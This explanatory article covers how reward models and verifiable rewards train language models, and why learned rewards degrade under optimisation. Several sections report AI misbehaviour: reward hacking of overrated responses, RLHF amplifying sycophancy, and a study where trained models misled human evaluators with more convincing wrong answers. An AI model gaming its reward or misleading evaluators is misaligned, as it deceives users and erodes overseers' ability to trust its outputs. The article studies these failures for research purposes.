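# Learned reward models and verifiable rewards: how to train language models where no automatic verifier exists

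## What are a reward model and a verifiable reward?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers give it further training, called post-training. Some of this is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or other models. Some is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, which is often easier to find than someone who can write good ones. For example, a developer may be unable to show a model how to solve a hard problem but still be able to check the final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training,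 bases its whole account of reinforcement learning on this point.

Developers have two main sources of scores. A reward model is a second model, fitted to judgements about which of two answers is better. A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct. Researchers applied reward models to video games and simulated control in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and they became widely known through ChatGPT in 2022. Training with verifiers spread after late 2024, with models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

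### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt x, it defines a probability distribution that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters.

A round begins with a batch of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose the policy writes four responses, which differ because sampling is partly random. Two give the correct answer, 77. One leaves out the prime 2 and gives 75, and one counts 1 as a prime and gives 78. The scoring step gives the two correct responses a reward of 1 and the others 0. Most methods then subtract a baseline, which is a typical score for that prompt. If the baseline is the average, 0.5, the correct responses end up with +0.5 and the wrong ones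 with −0.5.

The last step is the update. For each response, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that the response becomes more probable. The optimiser moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the adjusted score, and in the opposite direction if the score is negative:

change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(y | x)

The policy is now slightly more likely to write responses that end in 77. The next round starts from this updated policy, and a full run may repeat the cycle thousands of times or more. Common algorithms, such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), differ mainly in how they compute the baseline and limit the size of each step. GRPO computes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt.

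Usually, one reward covers the whole response. A response that digresses, makes a mistake, corrects it and arrives at 77 earns the same 1 as a clean derivation, and the simplest training methods then make every token in it more likely, including those in the mistake. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute the difficulty of assigning credit within a response to how sparse this reward is. Some reward models score each reasoning step separately, but they need much more detailed labels.

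### How a reward model learns from comparisons

We can score an answer to the prime-number question with arithmetic, but no such calculation exists for most of what people ask a chatbot. Asking human annotators for a numerical score does not work well, because people use numerical scales inconsistently. Annotators therefore usually see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The two responses and the label form a preference pair.

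To get from pairs to scores, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work in the same way, since a difference in Elo points estimates the probability that one player beats the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) makes this comparison and uses the formula to learn a reward from people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour.

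The reward model itself is normally a language model with one small addition, a layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. Fitting means adjusting its parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. For each pair the training loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks incorrectly by one point. The gradient with respect to the score difference is also almost three times as large for the incorrectly ranked pair. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on training.

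A reward model can be trained on a modest amount of data. The one for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for this kind of training, learned from about 33,000 prompts. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in several of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that when the team shuffled all the pairs together, a single pass through the data was enough for the reward model to overfit, meaning that it fit the training examples at the expense of new ones.

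Annotators can be language models as well as humans. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a family of openly documented models of the same name. They had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the ratings, took the top response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those rated lower. The rest of the procedure is the same whoever supplies the labels. With human labels, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

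The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) therefore shifts the scale so that human-written reference summaries score zero on average. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single underlying quality, so when people want different things, the reward model's scores are a compromise. If 73 annotators in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, the fitted gap is one point. The same split would give the same gap if all 100 were unsure and leaned only slightly towards A.

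### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drift

Training does not usually maximise the reward alone. The standard objective is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses over the training prompts. The second is the KL penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy gives an estimate of the divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and grows quickly when the policy puts much of its probability on responses that the reference model would almost never write.

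The number β sets the relative weight of the two terms. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one point, this policy produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. When β is small, small differences in reward, including mistaken ones, can therefore almost entirely determine which responses the policy produces.

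*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, whereas training on reward alone could collapse them into a single way of answering. It also keeps them close to the responses the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT paper applies the penalty at each token for a related reason, to limit overoptimization, which is continuing to train after increases in reward stop reflecting better responses.

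### Verifiers and the 0/1 reward

A verifiable reward is one computed by a verifier, which uses a rule instead of a reward model. For the prime-number question, the prompt or the training examples establish how to mark the final answer. A short program then extracts the marked answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the program the policy has written. In Lambert's example, the policy must write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier tests that it gives 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. Usually the response must pass every test to earn the reward, though some setups give partial credit.

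Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from the Tülu 3 report. Lambert and colleagues kept the objective above, including its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. They chose 10 based on pilot experiments; the size of the reward matters only relative to β. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. The verifier alone worked better than the verifier with a reward model's score added.

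Lambert concedes that rewarding a system for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Others had already used the idea to improve language models at mathematics before it was called RLVR. The team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but dropped that name because it suggests a single right answer, whereas many different programs can pass the same tests. RLVR requires a procedure that can check whether a response is correct.

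Pan and colleagues observe that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the algorithm. They also differ in what makes them difficult in practice. A reward model has to estimate quality from noisy judgements, while a verifier gives a cleaner signal that can be rare. If the policy fails a problem on every attempt, all the rewards are 0 and don't distinguish one attempt from another. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the same change in difficulty and concludes that the two methods complement each other. The KL penalty has also become less common in RLVR, and many recipes for reasoning models leave it out. One of its two purposes is to keep responses close to the reward model's training data, which doesn't apply when the verifier is a program that compares numbers and has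 no training data.

### Three kinds of task

How far verifiers can reach depends on the task, and three examples will serve for the rest of the discussion.

The prime-number question is an example of a task where a program can check the answer. Other examples are code with a test suite and formal proofs, which a proof checker can accept or reject.

Suppose a teacher asks why ice floats on water, and the reference answer is "ice is less dense than liquid water". A pupil who writes that water expands as it freezes, so a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water, is also right, but the two answers share few words. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines the usual correctness reward as 1 when the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 when it is not. Equivalence is easy to compute for numbers, but judging it for sentences requires some understanding of their meaning, which a program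 that only compares strings lacks.

The third example is a letter of advice to someone deciding whether to give up a secure job and move closer to an ailing parent. There is no reference answer, and two excellent letters could recommend opposite things. A letter can also give sound financial advice but be careless about the reader's feelings. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) likewise describes open-ended tasks in general as having many valid responses, several dimensions of quality, and no single criterion for success. A program could confirm that the letter stays under 500 words, but length is a small part of what makes it good advice. For letters like this one, developers have mostly relied on reward models.

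### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy, while off-policy data come from an earlier version of the policy or from a different model. The boundary is somewhat loose in practice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) still counts responses from the policy's immediately preceding steps as on-policy. The Tülu 3 runs generated responses and updated the policy in parallel, always training on the second-latest batch.

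The same distinction applies to preference pairs. One portion of the Tülu 3 preference data contained 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models and 19,444 in which one of the two responses came from the model about to be trained. Even the second kind soon stops being on-policy, because every update changes the policy. In the simplest recipe, developers collect all the pairs and fit the reward model before reinforcement learning begins, then leave it fixed. The reward model then scores new responses from a policy that moves further with each round from the models that wrote the pairs. This growing difference between the reward model's training data and the responses it scores is a case of distribution shift.

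## Why does a reward model become less accurate as training proceeds?

A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score throughout training. But its accuracy is an average over the responses it scores, so it can fall as the policy's responses change. Training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

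### How training multiplies overrated responses

To see why the KL-penalised objective leads to exponential reweighting, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. At the maximum no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. For a response y, its worth is

r(y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

plus a constant that is the same for all responses. Setting this equal for every y and solving for π gives

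π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Now write the score as true quality plus an error. The multiplier splits into e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β), so a response that the reward model overrates by one point gains exactly as much probability as a response that really is one point better.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study why trained models agree with users' mistakes. They note that algorithms such as PPO only approximate it, and only when a run is close to convergence. The formula still describes where training is heading.

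Suppose 99% of the reference model's responses to some prompt have a true value of 0, and the reward model correctly scores them at 0. The other 1% have a true value of −1, but the reward model scores them at +3. These might be letters of advice that praise the reader and then recommend something reckless. The reward model is right 99% of the time on test data from the reference model.

With β = 1, an ordinary response keeps a weight of 1 and an overrated one gets a weight of e^3, or about 20. The overrated kind then makes up

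0.01 × 20.1 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 20.1) ≈ 0.17

or 17% of the policy's output. With β = 0.5 the weight is e^6, about 403, and the share is 80%. The average score has risen from 0.03 to 2.4, while the average true value has fallen from −0.01 to −0.8. A reward model that erred on 1% of its test data now errs on most of the responses it has to score.

Underestimates, by contrast, become rarer during training. If the 1% were excellent responses that the reward model scored at −3, their share at β = 1 would shrink to 0.05%. The policy would lose some good answers, but the mistake would affect fewer of the responses being scored. Over a run, the errors in those responses therefore come to be mostly overestimates.

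In this example quality only gets worse, whereas real training usually improves it at first. The example also shows this initial improvement if half of the ordinary responses are worth +1 and half −1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. On the reference model's responses, the scores then have a correlation of 0.92 with true quality, and the reward model misranks only about 1% of pairs.

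| Policy | Share of overrated responses | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| β = 2 | 4% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| β = 1 | 12% | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 2.02 | −0.06 |
| β = 0.25 | 98% | 2.97 | −0.97 |

With a strong penalty, the policy gains mainly by replacing poor responses with good ones. As the penalty weakens, few poor responses remain, and the policy shifts towards overrated responses because they have the highest scores. The average score keeps rising. Quality rises and falls similarly in experiments with language models. The last two rows also meet the definition of reward hacking in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), because the scores correlate with true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that optimises them earns less true reward than the reference policy.

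Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression for how much any trait spreads. If a share p of the reference model's responses have the trait, then

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (W_with − W_without) / Z

where W_with and W_without are the average values of e^(r/β) among responses with and without it. In the first example this is 0.01 × 0.99 × (20.1 − 1) / 1.19, or about 16 percentage points, which takes the share from 1% to 17%. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a model that is confident of a fact has little room to become more sycophantic about it. The W terms are averages of exponentials, which the highest scores dominate when β is small. A trait can therefore spread even if responses with it score worse on average, as long as a few of them score extremely well.

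Best-of-N sampling produces the same selection without training. A developer draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the first example, that response is of the overrated kind 15% of the time with N = 16 and 63% with N = 100.

### Why old data gives the wrong fit for new responses

A reward model can fit its own training data as well as possible and still misjudge the outputs the policy produces as training changes it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this problem as covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct judgement of each input stays the same.

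If a reward model is trained on preference pairs from a policy π_1, then with unlimited labels, fitting finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on those pairs. After some updates the policy has become π_i, and the next update requires the parameters with the lowest average loss on pairs from π_i. The two sets of parameters are certain to perform equally well on pairs from π_i only while the policies are identical, which is typically true only for the first update. After that, the reward estimates and the gradients computed from them may not approach the right values, however many labels developers collect from π_1.

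This inequality alone does not prove that there is a problem, because the two sets of parameters could still be the same. If some setting of the parameters reproduced human judgement exactly, unlimited data from either policy would be enough to find it. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no such setting exists, a condition called misspecification.

Suppose the ideal letter of advice is 300 words long, and quality falls with the square of the distance from that length, so that a 200-word letter is worth −1 and a 100-word letter −4. All the labelled letters have between 100 and 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. The line rises by about three points per 100 words, which is close to right for those letters. But it gives a 500-word letter +8, when the true value is −4. More labels on short letters would only make the estimate of the same slope more precise. Labels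 on letters of 400 to 600 words would give a line that slopes down.

A more flexible reward model could fit a curve instead. But if nobody labelled a letter longer than 200 words, many curves would fit the data equally well, and some would keep rising beyond that length. So the shift does harm when the reward model cannot represent people's judgements, or when it has too little data on the kinds of responses the policy produces. Too little data is hard to avoid with language. The InstructGPT reward model learned from at most about 300,000 responses, so a kind of response that appears once in a million would probably be missing.

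Ackermann and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. Their reward model was a network with four hidden units, too few to reproduce the surface. It ranked points well around the starting policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. They then refitted the network to the same labels, giving more weight to points that the current policy was likely to choose, a technique called importance weighting. This restored accuracy near the current policy. They added no labels, so the old data must have contained enough information, and the limit was how much the small network could represent. Reward models for language are far larger, so missing data probably matters more for them than it did in this toy problem.

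### How small must the error be?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out pairs. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, ICML 2025) works out how far a low test error can guarantee a good policy. It measures a policy by its regret, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable, scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

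For a chosen error ε and regret L, a data distribution is called safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise. The combination of low error and high regret is called error-regret mismatch.

If the training data give every possible response some probability, a reward model with a small enough error on those data is safe to optimize. But this guarantee requires the error to be smaller than the probability of the rarest response, and this requirement is provably close to the best possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−500. No one can measure or reach an error that small.

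For a realistic ε the result is the opposite. Suppose a bad policy writes only responses that together make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward model can give those responses the highest score, be correct everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε. The policy that maximises its scores is then the bad one. Lukas Fluri's summary on the online forum LessWrong gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many languages and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these will hardly appear in the data. If there are 100 such styles with no overlap, at least one must have a share of 1% or less however developers distribute their data, so no distribution is safe when ε is about 1%.

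The team proves that a KL penalty is not enough to protect against reward model errors if, for every prompt, some bad response is sufficiently unlikely under the reference model. The penalty discourages rare responses, but it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose a harmful response has a reference probability of one in a million and all other responses score 0. With a penalty weight of β = 1, a score of 13.8 makes the harmful response half of the policy's output. At β = 0.1, a score of 1.4 is enough. Such a response appears in only about two of every million test pairs, so even a very wrong score barely changes the measured error.

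The theorems deal with the worst case. They establish whether a disastrous reward model exists among those that fit the data, but ordinary training may never produce it. For example, a network that has learned to penalise a harmful answer in English will often penalise it in French. Fluri concedes that deep learning does better than the worst case in many settings, and that nobody yet knows how much of what goes wrong in practice comes from these failures. But he says that he and his co-authors had to treat the learning procedure as a black box to get tractable results, and that the theorem about the KL penalty covers the actual loss and objective of RLHF. He also expects that theorem's condition to hold for real language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses. He argues that developers should have some minimal guarantee when their AI system could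 do real harm.

These results show that a reward model with low test error can still fail, but they don't show that failure is likely. Even the RLHF theorem allows any reward model that fits the data, including ones that gradient descent would not find. Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

A judge's rewards can stay fairly accurate as the policy changes during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on rewards from a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared these estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in a run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The judge also continued to separate right from wrong answers well, although nobody had calibrated it on this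 model's answers. This is weak evidence about tasks without definite answers, such as writing letters of advice, because the run was short and its questions all had definite answers.

### Following one network through the process

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study one kind of network fitted in one way, whereas Fluri and colleagues allowed any reward model. They represent each prompt and response as a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The true reward is a function of a single weighted sum of those numbers, and it has a maximum value. This is called a single-index model. The network must first learn which weighted sum determines the reward, then the shape of the function. It learns from noisy scores rather than preference pairs, which keeps the mathematics manageable.

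One approach gives high-reward examples extra weight when fitting the reward model, using the same exponential form as the KL-penalised optimum. It is judged by how much true reward the resulting policy earns, because a small error on the reference model's responses doesn't guarantee that the policy will do well. The upper bound on the loss from imperfect fitting is the error on the weighted examples multiplied by 1/β and by a coverage factor, which is large when those examples poorly match the responses that matter to the policy.

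A lower β therefore concentrates the policy on responses with the highest estimated reward, which is useful if the estimates are good, but it also magnifies the errors in them. For any tolerable loss, there is a range of acceptable values of β, below which the bound no longer guarantees the result. The team also finds that β should not be too low early in fitting, because before the network has found the right weighted sum, a low β makes it concentrate on a few misleading examples with high scores.

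The range narrows when an imperfect reward model chooses the weights, as it would in practice. If the weights come from the observed scores and the curve has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β multiplies the approximation-error part of the bound by about 3.4. If the weights come from an earlier reward model and the network uses ten independent weighted sums, halving β can multiply that part by 64. Both figures leave out the coverage factor, which also depends on β. The earlier model's errors determine where the next model fits most closely, which can be a narrow region that the earlier model wrongly rates as good.

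These are upper bounds, so a large value does not prove that the loss occurs. The analysis also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and it cuts off extreme inputs. Its main contribution is to show that the same dependence on β appears in the guarantees for an ordinary fitting procedure, so the concern applies even when no adversary chooses the worst reward model.

### Changes in the prompts and in the judges

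So far only the responses have changed, but a reward model scores a response together with its prompt. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two. They prove that

average scoring error on the policy's responses ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

where C measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from the training data. It is computed from the ratio between the new and old probabilities, and equals 1 if nothing has moved. In the first worked example with β = 0.5, C is about 8 and the square root is 0.4, so the bound allows an average error of 3.2. The actual error is also about 3.2. The bound is nearly exact here because the policy's probability has grown precisely where the reward model is wrong.

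Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If 1% of the labelled prompts are about caring for ailing parents but 20% of users ask about it, the prompt factor is about 2.2, even if the policy has not changed since the labels were collected. A KL penalty acts only on the response factor. To reduce the prompt factor, developers need labels on the questions users ask.

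The same prompt and pair of responses can also get a different label if the judges change. Users may have different preferences from the annotators whose choices trained the reward model, and the annotators may judge differently over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if stress or fatigue affects annotators' choices. The reward model then fits an average over their states of mind. Independent effects centred on a stable preference behave like noise and fade as the number of labels grows, but the effects do not fade if poor working conditions push many annotators in one direction for months.

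Exponential reweighting magnifies this bias as it does any other. If the bias adds half a point to the reward for overly soothing letters, then at β = 0.1 the odds of writing one rise by a factor of e^5, or about 150. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and propose a way to test it, but they have not measured the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from comparing chatbot responses.

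### When people prefer the worse answer

With unlimited labels for every new prompt and response, from the right people in a steady state of mind, a reward model could predict human choices perfectly. Training on it could still make the policy worse if people tend to choose the worse answer, because the target would be wrong from the start, regardless of distribution shift.

Shapira and colleagues analyse this case by assuming a reward model with unlimited data and no limit on what it can represent. They compare responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. When the annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreement if the annotators' average log-odds of preferring it are positive, so a few strong preferences for a correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. When the reward favours agreement, light training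 makes the policy more sycophantic, and more data would not prevent this.

The effect can be large even if the preference is moderate. Suppose 73% of annotators choose a flattering letter over a frank one, and the reward model correctly reflects this by scoring the flattering letter one point higher. If the reference model writes the flattering letter 10% of the time, the policy that maximises the objective writes it 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

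To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling then made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. A reward model that fails to identify the correct answer would produce the same pattern, so these results do not establish that the annotators preferred the wrong answers.

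*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about people, from two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, along with a response that either supported the user or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people rated the quality of supportive responses about 9% higher, but these responses made them less willing to repair the relationship. The participants were in the position of someone seeking advice, and paid annotators comparing two responses might be more detached. But if developers train a reward model on ratings from the people who receive the advice, it will learn to prefer supportive responses too.

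New labels can help tell these problems apart. If the reward model agrees with annotators on old responses but not on the policy's current ones, the responses have shifted. If they disagree only on new kinds of question, that suggests the prompts have changed. If annotators reverse the labels on old pairs, the judges have changed. None of these checks reveals a wrong target, because the reward model and the annotators still agree when the target is wrong. Finding a wrong target requires an outside standard, such as an answer key, an expert review or a record of how the advice turned out.

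The checks also rely on people judging new responses as well as they judged the old ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged the new responses less accurately. After language models were trained with a reward model built for the task, human evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct, and the wrong ones were more convincing. Labels collected on the new responses would therefore have contained more mistakes than labels on the old ones.

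## How much does the shift cost in experiments?

The theory predicts that quality rises and then falls as a policy moves towards high scores, but it does not determine when the fall begins or how steep it is. Measuring this with human judges is expensive because researchers need fresh judgements at many points in every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a model, and later studies have reused their design.

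### A reward model in place of the human

They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

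As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The improvement in gold score closely followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes how much the policy would gain per unit of distance from its starting point if nothing went wrong, and b describes how quickly the gains shrink with distance. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the policy is no better than at the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because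 its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it held. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the test extended the range from about 6 to 10. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to achieve the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation in the two methods. They look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

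Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, while b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. Small changes in b can greatly change the peak gold score and where it occurs. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20. Cutting b by an eighth, to 0.35, moves the peak to 41 and raises the gold score there by 25%.

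More data also helped, though the team found no equally simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

Two other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion one, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop diverging sooner, which ending the run early would also have done. The team warns that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

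Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the relationship between proxy and gold scores weakens. If the proxy overrates such responses, exponential reweighting makes them more common. Random noise in the proxy's scores could not have caused the fall by itself. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher proxy score still selects for a higher gold score, only less efficiently.

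The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve fits well, but so does a simple quadratic in d. The evidence is therefore stronger for a rise and fall than for one exact formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

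### What a simulated human can and cannot show

A gold model can label as many responses as an experiment needs, and it always labels the same response the same way. Researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the amount of data, and attribute the result to that change. They can also measure the whole curve, including the part after the peak, where a developer would normally have stopped. These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels when a policy is optimised against it.

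According to Gao and colleagues, the design's main limitation is that it cannot show whether the gold model's scores match what people want. It also leaves out cases in which annotators themselves choose the worse answer. The gold model is itself learned, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy moves away from the gold model's training data. If the gold model overrates the same responses as the proxy, the shared mistake looks like an improvement. Shared mistakes are likely when both models come from the same family of language models, as they did here. The gold score may therefore peak after people would have stopped seeing any improvement.

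### Experiments with human preference data

Two studies from 2023 used preferences collected from people. The simpler one, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), trained no policy. It tested a small public reward model on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. It then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, kept the human labels, and tested the model again.

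| What changed | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives 80% confidence to 100 choices and gets 80 of them right has no calibration error on those choices. Changing the responses removed almost a third of the reward model's advantage over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, while changing the prompts removed less than a tenth.

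The team also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the responses at random. When they altered only a few words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they altered many, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. This is worrying for training, because a policy moves away from familiar responses gradually and so passes through the region where the reward model is overconfident.

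Neither change closely resembles what training does to responses. Machine translation can make a summary worse, so some of the original labels may no longer apply. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes do not represent any real shift. More importantly, training selects responses for their high scores, and nobody selected the altered responses that way.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined responses selected this way. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of training text. For each task, they then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

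On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no difference between them. But when two of them picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different copies, and 57% if they came from the same one.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because several summaries may be about equally good, so the scores are more informative. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above its average. The improvement was only 1.68 points when scored by models built from other copies, so about a quarter of the apparent gain showed up only in the scores of the model that picked the summary. The share was about a fifth for the smallest models, so making the reward models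 14 times larger did not close the gap.

The size of the reward model did matter in reinforcement learning. The team trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, then scored them with a reward model that was larger than those used in training but fitted to the same human data. When training against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose each time the penalty was weakened, from −0.74 to 1.73. With a 220-million-parameter one, it rose from −0.97 to −0.40 and then dropped to −1.78, lower than under the strongest penalty.

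Even the results for the larger reward models looked worse when the team changed the evaluator. They used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these preference data, to compare the trained policies with the original one. Its comparisons showed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward model can share its mistakes, so it tends to underestimate reward hacking.

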